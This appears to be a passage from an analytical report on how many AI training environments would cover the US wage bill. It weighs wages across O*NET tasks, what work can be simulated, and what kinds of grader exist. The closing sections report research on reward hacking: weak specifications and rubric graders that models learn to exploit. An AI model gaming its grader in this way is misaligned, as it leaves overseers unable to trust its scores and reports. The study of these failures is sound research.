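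Suppose an economy has only two occupations, each with two task statements. It employs 100,000 billing clerks at $50,000 each, for a wage bill of $5 billion, and 10,000 actuaries at $100,000 each, for a wage bill of $1 billion.

| Statement (invented figures) | Importance × frequency | Share of occupation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks: record payments | 4 × 6 = 24 | 75% | $3.75 billion |
| Clerks: prepare annual summaries | 4 × 2 = 8 | 25% | $1.25 billion |
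| Actuaries: calculate premiums | 5 × 6 = 30 | 60% | $0.6 billion |
| Actuaries: explain results to clients | 4 × 5 = 20 | 40% | $0.4 billion |

An environment for recording payments covers 25% of the statements but 62.5% of the wages. Environments for the actuaries' two statements cover 50% of the statements but only 17% of the wages.

Researchers disagree about what should go into the score. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), which builds physical simulations for training robots, uses importance and frequency. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, adds O\*NET's relevance percentage to those two. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use importance alone. In the example, using importance alone would split the clerks' wage bill evenly between their two statements, and the environment for recording payments would cover 42% of wages instead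 of 62.5%.

The wage in the formula has to be the mean, because multiplying employment by the median understates total pay when a few people earn far more than the rest. Wang and colleagues used median salaries to estimate how much money each kind of work represents. For general and operations managers, the median hourly wage is $50.85 and the mean is $64.87, so using the median would make their wage bill 22% too small.

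The estimator has to work around gaps in the data. In the O\*NET releases that Patwardhan and colleagues used, software developers had no ratings, so their task statements got weights based on a simple count. Forty-seven of the government's wage categories are catch-all titles with no task statements to divide the wages among. Other wage categories correspond to several O\*NET occupations. For example, home health aides and personal care aides have separate lists of task statements but a single wage figure, so the estimator has to combine the lists.

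### Half the wages are in 51 occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives employment and wages for about 830 occupations in May 2025. Multiplying the two for each occupation and summing gives a total wage bill of $10.85 trillion. The ten biggest occupations account for 19% of it, 51 for half, and about 286 for 90%.

| Occupation | Employment | Mean wage | Wage bill | Share of total |
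|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | 3,503,020 | $134,940 | $473 billion | 4.4% |
| Registered nurses | 3,379,720 | $101,420 | $343 billion | 3.2% |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250 billion | 2.3% |
| Financial managers | 841,710 | $186,910 | $157 billion | 1.4% |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,305,810 | $36,120 | $156 billion | 1.4% |

The last two rows show how much difference wages make. There are five times as many aides as financial managers, so a count of workers would give the aides five times the weight, but employers pay the two groups about the same in total.

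Some of this concentration comes from how the government draws its categories. It counts "general and operations managers" as one occupation, though they run very different kinds of business, but splits physicians into 13. Counted as one occupation, physicians would rank fourth, with a wage bill of $209 billion. Covering the work of a restaurant-chain manager and a chemical-plant manager may well take more separate environments than covering two kinds of physician. So we can't conclude that 51 environments, or any fixed multiple of 51, would cover half of all wages.

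### Concentration among task statements

No one appears to have published figures on how concentrated wages are across task statements or groups of similar activities. But a rough calculation is possible from the wage tables, because total wages vary far more between occupations than O\*NET's ratings vary within them.

Patwardhan and colleagues published the share they gave to each of the 16 statements for counter and rental clerks, who rent out things like cars and tools. The shares range from 4.81%, for allocating equipment to people at sporting events, to 6.97%, for computing charges and receiving payments. The occupation's wage bill is $18.3 billion, so each statement is worth between $0.88 billion and $1.28 billion. Dividing the money equally instead of using the ratings would give each statement $1.14 billion, which is within about 30% of every rated value.

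The differences between occupations are much larger. If general and operations managers had O\*NET's average of 20 task statements, all weighted equally, each statement would represent about $24 billion in wages, more than the total wages of all counter and rental clerks. On the same assumption, a nursing statement would represent $17 billion and a software development statement $12.5 billion.

A task statement's weight depends mostly on which occupation it belongs to, so wages should be roughly as concentrated among statements as they are among occupations. The 51 occupations that account for half of all wages are 6% of those in the wage tables. If every occupation had the same number of statements and its wages were split equally among them, about 1,160 of O\*NET's 18,838 statements would account for half of all wages, and about 6,490 would account for 90%. The true numbers are probably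 lower, because workers don't divide their time evenly among tasks.

### How GDPval chose 44 occupations

GDPval's developer had a limited budget and used wages to decide what to include. GDPval tests models instead of training them, but a developer of training environments would also have to choose what to include.

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and assigned every occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. In each sector, they then took the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that were mainly digital. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to label each task statement as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if digital statements made up at least 60% of it by weight. This gave them four occupations in retail trade and five in each of the other sectors, for a total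 of 44.

Patwardhan and colleagues put the combined earnings of these occupations at $3 trillion a year, using May 2024 wages. At May 2025 wages the total is $3.09 trillion, or 28% of the national wage bill. Seven of the ten biggest occupations are on the list, and those seven earn more than half of that total.

GDPval's 44 occupations earn 28% of all wages, while the 51 biggest occupations earn 50%. GDPval's share is lower partly because it leaves out physical jobs such as freight handling and home care, and partly because it has a quota of five occupations per sector. The information sector's five, which include film editors and journalists, earn about $35 billion in total. Management analysts earn $102 billion but aren't on the list, probably because five bigger occupations filled the quota for professional services. The quota lowers the share of wages covered but adds variety, which may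 be worthwhile if training on varied work helps an agent more than extra practice in a few large fields.

The 28% also includes all the wages paid in the occupations, though GDPval tests only some of their work. The benchmark excludes work that involves communication between people, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that workers don't write down). That must leave out much of a general manager's job. GPT-4o also classified 81% of registered nurses' work as digital, which is hard to believe of a job with so much bedside care. Nurses account for 11% of the wages in GDPval's occupations.

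GDPval gives each occupation it covers about 30 test tasks, regardless of the occupation's total wages. That is one task for every $16 billion paid to general and operations managers, and one for every $70 million paid to private detectives. An average score over all 1,320 tasks therefore counts the two occupations equally. To get a score for the whole economy, one would have to weight the results by wages.

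### The estimate becomes a curve

Because wages are so concentrated, the number of environments needed depends heavily on the share of wages they are meant to cover. In the formula for N, T becomes the number of task statements needed to reach that share. The table below assumes that all occupations have the same number of equally weighted statements and that one environment can stand for ten of them (k = 10). It ignores unlisted work and differences between firms, and it still includes physical work.

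| Share of wages | Occupations | Task statements | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 10 | 230 | 23 |
| 50% | 51 | 1,160 | 116 |
| 67% | 100 | 2,270 | 227 |
| 90% | 286 | 6,490 | 649 |
| 100% | 830 | 18,838 | 1,884 |

Each of the first 23 environments adds about $90 billion of wages to the total, while the last 1,235 add less than $1 billion each. Under the same assumptions, the number of environments needed to cover "most of the work" rises from about 116 if that means just over half to 649 if it means 90%. A different value of k would change all the environment counts in proportion but not the shape of the curve.

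In practice k won't be the same everywhere. An environment for reconciling accounts could serve bookkeepers, accountants and auditors, and its weight would be the sum of the weights of the statements it covers in all three occupations. So a developer should rank environments instead of occupations. The simplest method is to build the environment that covers the most uncovered wages per dollar of building cost, recalculate what is still uncovered, and repeat. Widely shared environments would come early and make the start of the curve steeper. Big categories like general managers would make it flatter, because their work is so varied that covering their wages would take more environments than the table allows.

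The curve doesn't have to be smooth, either. Aggarwal and Welleck count a physical action as covered only if the chosen simulations supply every capability it requires. Tightening a bolt, for example, requires a realistic screw thread and a robot that can limit its torque. Under this rule, a simulation may add no coverage until another one is in place, and then add a lot. Adding simulations one at a time could therefore miss good combinations, so Aggarwal and Welleck chose them in batches. The same can be true of office work that needs several applications.

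Cost limits how far along the curve a developer would want to go. Each environment has a fixed building cost, so it needs to apply to enough work to repay that cost. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink similarly argue that the effect on employment depends partly on whether the wages saved cover the cost of building the environment.

Geographers are at the far end of the curve. The US has about 1,400 of them, and their wages total $143 million a year, or about $7 million for each of their 20 task statements if the statements are weighted equally. An environment for one statement might cost $600,000, the figure used earlier for a replica with 300 training tasks. If the developer earned fees equal to 1% of the wages, it would receive about $72,000 a year and need more than eight years to recover that cost. For one of the general managers' statements, it would need about a day. If a single environment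 could cover all 20 of the geographers' statements, the developer would recover the cost in about five months. Sharing environments across more statements therefore makes it worthwhile to cover smaller occupations.

### Where wages mislead

The weakest part of the method is dividing an occupation's wages among its tasks, because O\*NET's ratings don't measure hours. Dealing with an engine failure is among a pilot's most important tasks, but it takes up almost none of their working time. Wang and colleagues, who weighted work activities by importance, warn that their results are not the number of people performing each activity.

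Including frequency helps less than it might seem. On O\*NET's seven-category scale, an hourly activity scores only seven times as much as a yearly one, though someone working full-time would do it about 2,000 times as often. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories aren't evenly spaced and use them only as a proxy. Using true counts instead would give too little weight to infrequent activities that take a long time, such as preparing the annual accounts, which may take weeks.

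The errors could be large. If a rental clerk spent 60% of the week taking payments, the published share of 7% would be too small by a factor of almost nine. A better estimate would require knowing how long each task takes and how often it comes up. GDPval provides only the first. Its experts estimated the time for each test task, which averaged seven hours, and Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied that time by the occupation's median hourly wage to give the task a dollar value. If a worker produced a seven-hour report every month, it would take 84 hours a year, or 4% of a full-time job. Asking a sample of workers how long their tasks take and how often they do them would be slow, but it would replace the most doubtful step in the calculation. The 51 largest occupations would be a sensible place to start.

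For most occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates annual pay by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, as if everyone worked full time. This overstates the wage bill for occupations with many part-time workers. Fast food and counter workers have a wage bill of $124 billion by this method, but it would be about $77 billion if they averaged 25 hours a week. Wage bills for other occupations are too low because the bureau's survey excludes the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, most of agriculture, overtime pay and benefits. The figure for lawyers is probably too low, since many are partners or work for themselves.

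Wages, however well measured, are only part of value added, the contribution to GDP, which also includes profits and rents. GDPval includes the real estate sector because it contributes more than 5% of GDP, but the five occupations it chose from the sector earn only about $64 billion, or 0.6% of all wages. Much of the sector's value added is rent, including the rent that statisticians estimate homeowners would pay for their own homes. Scaling every wage bill up to GDP by the same ratio, as Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck did for software, doesn't correct for these differences between sectors. Wages are the right measure for estimating how much paid labour agents could learn to do, but a poor guide to how much output would rise.

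A low-wage step can also hold up an expensive process. Cargo and freight agents earn about $5.6 billion a year, or 0.05% of the wage bill, so an estimator who ranks tasks by wages would rank their work low. But a container with an error in its customs papers stays in port, however well an AI system handles the purchasing, accounting and scheduling around it. Suppose a process has ten steps, and environments cover a random 90% of the steps in the economy. Only about 35% of such processes would have all ten steps covered (0.9^10). The uncovered steps might account for little of the wage bill, but each would still need a person.

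A developer can allow for this by tracing some valuable processes from beginning to end, such as an order from purchase to delivery, and listing the steps that the highest-ranked environments don't cover. Low-wage steps that appear in many processes should move up the ranking, even though their wages alone wouldn't justify it.

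## Setting aside work that is not done on a computer

A nurse's wages count towards the economy's total whether the nurse is updating a patient's chart or changing a dressing, but a developer can build a software environment only for updating the chart. The simulable share, s, excludes work like changing dressings. Published estimates of the remaining work range from 11% to 56% of O\*NET's task statements, mostly because researchers use different criteria to exclude physical work.

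### Three tests that sound alike

Some researchers keep work that people do on a computer today, some keep work that people could do remotely, and some keep work that a developer could simulate in software. All three tests include bank reconciliation and exclude cleaning hotel rooms, but the choice of test matters a great deal for the work in between.

| Work | On a computer today? | Possible remotely? | Possible to simulate? |
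|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling bank records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interviewing a job applicant in person | No | Yes | Roughly, if a second model plays the applicant |
| Running a power plant from its control room | Largely | Rarely | Yes, given a good model of the plant |
| Cleaning hotel rooms | No | No | No |

The formula for N needs the simulation test because some work that people must do on site can be simulated for training. For example, a control-room operator has to be at the plant, but an agent can train with only the readings, the controls and a program that calculates how the plant responds.

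Some computer work fails the same test. Aggarwal and colleagues rejected some programs because they require special hardware, such as CNC machines (computer-controlled cutting tools). A machinist may enter every instruction on a screen, but whether the instructions were right depends on what happens to the metal.

### From 56% of statements to 11%

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used the criterion closest to the simulation test. They told a language model to reject a task statement if the work "irreducibly requires physical embodiment" and to pass it if people could do the work primarily through digital means. Of the 17,893 statements with valid scores, 10,045 (56%) passed.

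The choice of model made little difference. Two other models rejected 42.8% and 43.5% of the statements, and each pair of models agreed on at least 93.6% of them. This shows that the instructions were clear enough to apply consistently, though models following the same instructions can make the same mistakes.

An s of 56% is probably too high, because work can be free of physical demands and still be hard to simulate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink separately scored how easy the work would be to simulate for each statement that passed, giving the lowest scores to work that depends on live markets or on real people with something at stake. The average was 5.6 out of 10, and at least a quarter of the statements scored 4 or less. Excluding that quarter would reduce s to 42% or lower.

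In Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work*, GPT-4o labelled 34% of O\*NET's tasks as remote, meaning that someone could do them entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 task statements, or about 31%, as involving computer use. They had a model label tasks as digital or physical based on what each primarily requires.

A lot of work is neither computer work nor manual labour, such as a manager settling a dispute between two employees. Such work might pass a test that rejects only what "irreducibly" needs a body, but fail one that requires computer use. This probably explains much of the gap between 31% and 56%. Both Epoch AI and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published their labels, so an estimator could check by reading the statements they labelled differently.

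The 2,131 statements that Shao and colleagues kept for their survey of workers are only 11% of the ones they started with, because each statement had to pass four filters:

- GPT-4o had to judge that the occupation mainly involves using computers.
- GPT-4o had to judge that a worker could finish the task on a computer.
- O\*NET had to have labelled the statement as core or supplemental.
- Workers had to do the task more than monthly.

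Only the second of these filters tests whether the task itself is computer work, and the others remove a good deal of computer work. If GPT-4o classifies plumbers as not mainly using computers, the filter removes their invoicing as well as their pipe fitting. The frequency filter removes annual accounts, and the label filter removes statements that O\*NET does not yet have ratings for. The remaining list is reasonable for a survey but much too small to use for s.

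| Source | What a statement must satisfy | Share that passes | Out of 18,838 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Doesn't need a body | 56% | 10,600 |
| Epoch AI | Possible entirely from home | 34% | 6,400 |
| Wang and colleagues | Involves computer use | 31% | 5,800 |
| Shao and colleagues | Passes all four filters | 11% | 2,100 |

Apart from the survey list, the estimates of s differ by less than a factor of two. Since N is proportional to s, this adds only modest uncertainty to N compared with k.

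### Jobs that people can do from home

An older and better-known figure comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when economists wanted to know how much work could continue under stay-at-home orders. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages.

Dingel and Neiman classified whole occupations, using workers' answers to O\*NET's surveys about their working conditions and activities. A single answer could rule an occupation out, for instance if most of its workers were outdoors every day or if operating vehicles or equipment was very important to the job. They counted the remaining occupations as possible to do from home. They call the result an upper bound because they ignored many things that would make working from home difficult but not impossible.

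The classification of borderline occupations can change the total substantially. The method classified 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in April 2020, when many schools were teaching online. Reclassifying them would have lowered the estimate by about six percentage points. Dingel and Neiman also rated each occupation by their own judgement and estimated that 32% of jobs, accounting for 42% of wages, could be done from home. The two agreed on about 85% of occupations.

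Epoch AI's more recent analysis found that the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Counting only the top three tasks raised the share to 18%. Epoch AI suggests that these figures are lower than Dingel and Neiman's 37% partly because the pandemic temporarily changed people's standards for what they could do adequately at a distance. The figures also differ because the 37% is a share of jobs, so large occupations like teaching count for more, while the 13% gives every occupation equal weight.

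In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) measured how much remote work employers actually allow. They used a language model to search nearly 600 million job advertisements from five English-speaking countries for offers of at least one remote day a week. Such data are useful for studying offices and commuting, but they shouldn't affect s, because a bank's rule that analysts work in the office five days a week doesn't change whether a developer can simulate their spreadsheets.

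### Digital work is better paid

Dingel and Neiman's two percentages imply that jobs people can do from home pay about 45% more on average than other jobs. So environments could probably cover a larger share of wages than of task statements.

Wang and colleagues' figures for three well-paid groups suggest the same. They estimate that digital work makes up 88% of management, 71% of architecture and engineering, and 70% of legal work. Suppose an economy has only general and operations managers, who earn $473 billion in total, and home health and personal care aides, who earn $156 billion. Each occupation has 20 task statements of equal weight. If 88% of the managers' statements and 10% of the aides' (an invented figure) are digital, then digital statements make up 49% of the total but account for 69% of the wages.

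An estimate needs both percentages. T counts statements, so s has to be a share of statements. The wage-weighted percentage is for calculating coverage, which is a share of wages. In this example, using 69% for s in the formula for N would overstate the number of environments by two-fifths.

The estimator also has to measure s on the same statements that T counts. A developer who targets only the 51 occupations that earn half of all wages can't assume that 56% of those occupations' statements will pass. The occupations include software developers and financial managers, but also nurses and care aides, so the right figure could be higher or lower. The developer can calculate it from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's published labels.

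The three well-paid groups also show how much the answer depends on whether one classifies tasks or whole jobs.

| Occupational group | Digital share of work | Jobs possible from home, by survey answers | Jobs possible from home, by the economists' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| Legal | 70% | 97% | 84% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 61% | 88% |

Nearly all lawyers could work from home, but part of their work there would be talking to people, which a model may not label as digital. By contrast, the survey method can exclude engineers even though most of their work is digital, because one physical requirement is enough to exclude an entire occupation.

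### Work that is partly physical

A test based on remote work would wrongly exclude some work, such as monitoring a power plant. Dingel and Neiman's rule about operating equipment would probably rule it out. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found power plant operators, gas plant operators and air traffic controllers relatively well suited to reinforcement learning, because their instruments give immediate feedback and they choose among a limited set of actions.

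The estimator should still go through the operators' statements one at a time. Adjusting output in response to a gauge can go into an environment, but walking round the plant to look for a leak can't. The environment is also limited by its model of the plant. If the model has no sticking valves, the agent can't practise noticing one, and handling rare faults is a large part of why plants have operators.

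Nurses are harder to classify, and they matter more because together they earn $343 billion a year. Nursing passed the 60% threshold that Patwardhan and colleagues set for digital occupations, and so did supervising production workers, who are mostly on a factory floor. Dingel and Neiman found that only 5% of jobs in the group that includes nurses could be done from home, and only 1% in the group that includes production supervisors.

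Patwardhan and colleagues tested their measure against an established economic classification of tasks. As expected, occupations with more digital tasks tended to involve more analysis and less manual work. This is good evidence that the measure ranks occupations sensibly, but it doesn't show that nurses belong above the 60% threshold. An error of a few points near that threshold can also add or remove an occupation's entire wage bill.

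Classifying each statement about nurses' work separately avoids this problem. If record-keeping and other desk work made up 30% of the occupation by wage weight (another invented figure), an estimator would count at most $103 billion as work that environments could cover, instead of all $343 billion or nothing.

Some single statements also combine computer work with other work, such as one about observing patients and recording their symptoms. A developer could supply the observations as a file and have the agent write the record, but the agent would then get no practice at noticing that a patient looks unwell.

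A surveyor who visits a building and then writes a report poses a similar problem. An environment can provide photographs, measurements and notes, and a grader can compare the agent's report with an expert's. But the agent doesn't decide which wall to photograph or whether to lift the carpet, because somebody already has. It makes sense to split the statement describing this work in two, count the report as simulable and leave out the visit. Whoever makes the estimate would then have to ask some surveyors how long each part takes and split the wage weight accordingly.

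### What remains of the job

Most occupations include both physical and non-physical tasks. Of the 894 occupations that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored, only 47, including dishwashers and stonemasons, consist entirely of physical tasks. Microbiologists and hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients) are more typical, because they combine laboratory work or patient care with analysis and documentation.

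Remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. If each task independently had a 34% chance of being remote, the top five tasks would all be remote in fewer than 1% of occupations (0.34^5), but Epoch AI's figure is 13%. The other 87% of occupations have at least one important task that someone has to do in person, so the fact that 34% of tasks are remote does not mean that 34% of jobs are.

*The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the tasks exposed to AI. It discusses Dario Amodei's suggestion that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could expand to fill the worker's day. Alternatively, workers such as lawyers could have less to do, and firms would need fewer of them. The number of environments would be the same in both cases, so an estimate of coverage can't predict how many jobs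 will disappear.

Physical work could also limit the value of automating everything else. Dingel and Neiman thought that jobs people can do at home probably depend in important ways on jobs that must be done elsewhere, and vice versa. Epoch AI argues that physical tasks are unlikely to become a major bottleneck, partly because US GDP fell by only about 9% in early 2020 even though roughly a third of workers switched to working remotely.

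The pandemic is weak evidence for this. Nurses, farm workers and warehouse staff kept working in person, so the economy never had a large increase in remote work without a matching increase in physical work, as it would if only remote work were automated. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the fall in GDP may have been small because people could already do more of their tasks remotely than anyone had realised.

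Physics simulations, which developers use to train robots, can bring some of the excluded work back into the estimate, but they are still very limited. Wang and colleagues found that many robotics benchmarks test only basic movements such as grasping and pushing, and that others use simple instructions like picking up trash. An estimator who includes such simulations should count them separately from office environments, because they need different software and applying what the agent learns requires a robot.

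## Judging which tasks have outcomes that can be checked automatically

A program can check a payslip with near certainty, but a developer can copy a manager's inbox, spreadsheets and calendar into an environment and still have no way to score the manager's decisions. A lack of graders therefore limits coverage, though not N. How much it does so depends mainly on how well rubrics work. A language model with a rubric can score almost any document, but the evidence is mixed on how often a higher score means better work.

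### Six kinds of grader

The table runs from the strictest kind of grader to the loosest.

| Grader | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A financial analyst calculates a growth rate | It rejects a correct figure in an unexpected form |
| Program test | A software developer fixes a bug | Badly designed code passes |
| Comparison of final states | An order clerk cancels an order and refunds the customer | The agent skips a check that leaves no trace |
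| Rubric scored by a model | A doctor answers a patient's question | The answer mentions every required topic but gets one wrong |
| Expert judgment | A lawyer writes an opinion on a case | Experts are slow and disagree |
| Real outcome | A general manager picks a site for a new branch | The result arrives years later and depends partly on luck |

Strict graders give wrong results when they check the wrong thing. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes graders that recalculate answers independently and typically tolerate an error of 0.0001. If a company's revenue grows from $200 million to $300 million in five years, the annual growth rate is 8.4472%. An agent that rounded this to 8.4%, as an analyst might, would fail.

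Program tests tend to err in the other direction, by passing weak work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass a project's tests, though some make better design choices than others. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. A model can write nonsense and still pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c".

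Even a mathematical proof that a program is correct shows only that the program meets its written specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs that a computer can prove correct. Some of the specifications were so weak that the model could earn rewards easily. After the researchers removed those specifications, the model's reward on held-out tasks ended at 9.7%.

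For the order clerk, the grader compares the shop's database after the attempt with the correct version. An agent that skipped a required identity check might still produce the correct database. The developer can fix this by logging identity checks, but only if they anticipate the problem.

Experts can notice such things, but they are expensive and often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison of GDPval deliverables took an expert over an hour on average. At an hour per attempt, scoring 64 attempts at one training task would take more than a week and a half of full-time work. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average, comparable to several grades.

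The real outcome of choosing a site for a new branch isn't enough to train an agent with GRPO, because GRPO needs many attempts at the same problem and the company opens the branch only once. Even after waiting three years, the company wouldn't know how the other sites would have done. A simulated market could give an answer immediately, but the agent would then learn any mistakes in the simulation.

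### An index for the whole inventory

Nobody can build a grader for every task statement to find out which tasks can be checked automatically, so an estimator needs an easier way to judge them. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink turned their models' judgments of feasibility into an index. Statements that describe physical tasks get zero, and a language model scores the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

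| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge, and they disagree | A program can check with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Already digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Key information is tacit or physical | All information is available digitally | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure | 4.4 |
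| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on one another | A single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Rare, late and only about the whole | Immediate and specific at every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complex proprietary screens | Text, code or a machine interface | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | Quality lies in a process or relationship | A self-contained product that a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

The formula rescales the average of the eight scores to run from 0 to 100:

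index = (average score − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

An occupation's index is the average across its task statements, weighted by O\*NET's importance ratings. The weighting hardly matters, since weighted and unweighted results correlate at 0.9995.

Data entry keyers have the highest index, at 76.08, followed by proofreaders (75.51), payroll clerks (75.16) and order clerks (74.25). The 47 wholly physical occupations all score zero. The average is 29.0 for occupations and 52.0 for the statements that don't need a body.

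Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with the best-known measure of exposure to AI, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. That measure asks whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. In its most widely cited version, tasks that would need extra software to achieve this count half as much as tasks that wouldn't.

Across all task statements, exposure and gradability correlate at 0.912 between occupations, mostly because both measures give low scores to physical jobs. The correlation falls to 0.379 when both leave out physical work, and to −0.102 when human labels replace GPT-4's. Rai similarly argues that Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 scores largely measure how much cognitive work a job involves. Within office work, exposure is a poor substitute for gradability. For example, a language model can save an editor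 a lot of time, but it is hard to write a program that checks whether the edited chapter is better.

### What the average hides

A more basic problem with the index is that a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. A task statement that scores 1 on verification and 9 on every other dimension averages 8, which gives it an index of 77.8, higher than the average for data entry keyers. Yet this work may have no usable reward at all, and convenient software and tidy output can't make up for that.

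Such an extreme profile should be rare, because scores on the dimensions are mostly correlated, and a single common factor accounts for 69% of their variation. But a milder version is plausible. At least a quarter of the non-physical statements score 3 or lower on verification, and a statement that scored 3 on verification and 7 on every other dimension would have an index of 61.1, well above the average of 52.0.

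Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no better suited to reinforcement learning than one that can be simulated but not verified. This argument supports using the lowest score rather than the average. They also call simulability a prerequisite, and their prompt has the model predict which dimension will be the "binding constraint" before it scores any of them. Taking the lower of the verification and simulability scores would fit this reasoning better, and would give the statement in the first example a score of 0 instead of 77.8. An estimator can easily recalculate the index this way from the published scores.

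The average can mislead, as it does for counsellors. The index gives psychotherapy outcomes as its example of contested professional judgment, the bottom of its verification scale. Yet mental health counsellors and family therapists score five to seven points above the median occupation. The median is low because so many jobs are physical, but a developer using the ranking to choose what to build would still put counselling ahead of most other work.

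The prompt also builds in some optimism. It includes an instruction to count methods that are plausible within five years, and a claim that recent research has shown subjective tasks to be feasible if developers can break them into verifiable criteria. The verification scores therefore depend partly on the assumption that rubrics work.

### Why agreement between models isn't enough

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other models. Scores from the three models correlate at about 0.97 for occupations and 0.87 to 0.90 for individual statements.

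*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result from using Eloundou and colleagues' criteria. Its three models agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Changing the model also turned a significant negative estimate of AI's effect on local labour markets into an insignificant positive one.

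The two results conflict less than they seem to, because averaging about 20 statements per occupation cancels out many individual disagreements, and a correlation ignores differences in level. One of the three models in the first study, GLM-5.3, gave non-physical statements an average index of 59.6, against about 52 from the other two. It ranked occupations in nearly the same order, but more statements would pass any fixed cut-off with its scores.

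The zeros for physical work also inflate the correlations. Judging by the published averages and spread, about 80% of the variation in the statements' scores comes from whether they passed the physical test. Two models that agreed perfectly on that test and then scored everything else at random would still correlate at about 0.8. The real models correlated more strongly than that, but their agreement about office work must be weaker than their overall correlations.

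Other studies found similar results. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models scored tasks from Chinese job advertisements. Their agreement was 0.92 on how much manual skill a task needs, but only 0.57 on how much it depends on human strengths that complement AI. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) reports that two Claude models' scores for 114 tasks correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.31 and 0.41 with an OpenAI model's scores.

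Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that their scores were right, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the grading rules didn't cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while the models overwhelmingly settled on one, so the models' marks alone would not have revealed the dispute.

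Repeating the scoring with the same model doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers. Two gave almost identical verdicts when asked repeatedly but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. Testing whether a verification score is valid requires building graders for a random sample of task statements and asking people in the relevant occupations whether the work the graders score highest is good.

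### Do rubrics work as rewards?

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a simple way to turn a rubric into a reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

If a patient asks about chest pain, the rubric might give a weight of 1.0 to advising emergency care, 0.7 to asking how long the pain has lasted, and 0.3 to explaining possible causes. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria scores 1.3 ÷ 2.0, or 0.65. An exact-answer grader is a rubric with one criterion.

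Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% after training with a judge that gave each answer a mark out of ten. Training with rubrics written by a language model raised the score to 32.0%, or 35.9% if the language model was given a good reference answer. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. This suggests that experts need to supply good answers but not necessarily rubrics, which makes the method much cheaper to extend to new work.

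Some evidence comes from office work too. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 prompts with expert rubrics, mostly for business writing and scheduling. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside benchmarks rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data, but gains on outside benchmarks are harder to dismiss than gains on the company's own.

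*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most worrying evidence. The researchers trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the grader, and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. At each stage of training, they examined the criteria that the grader had just started to mark as met. With the weak grader, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

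A better grader therefore helps a lot, but it can't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel to compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

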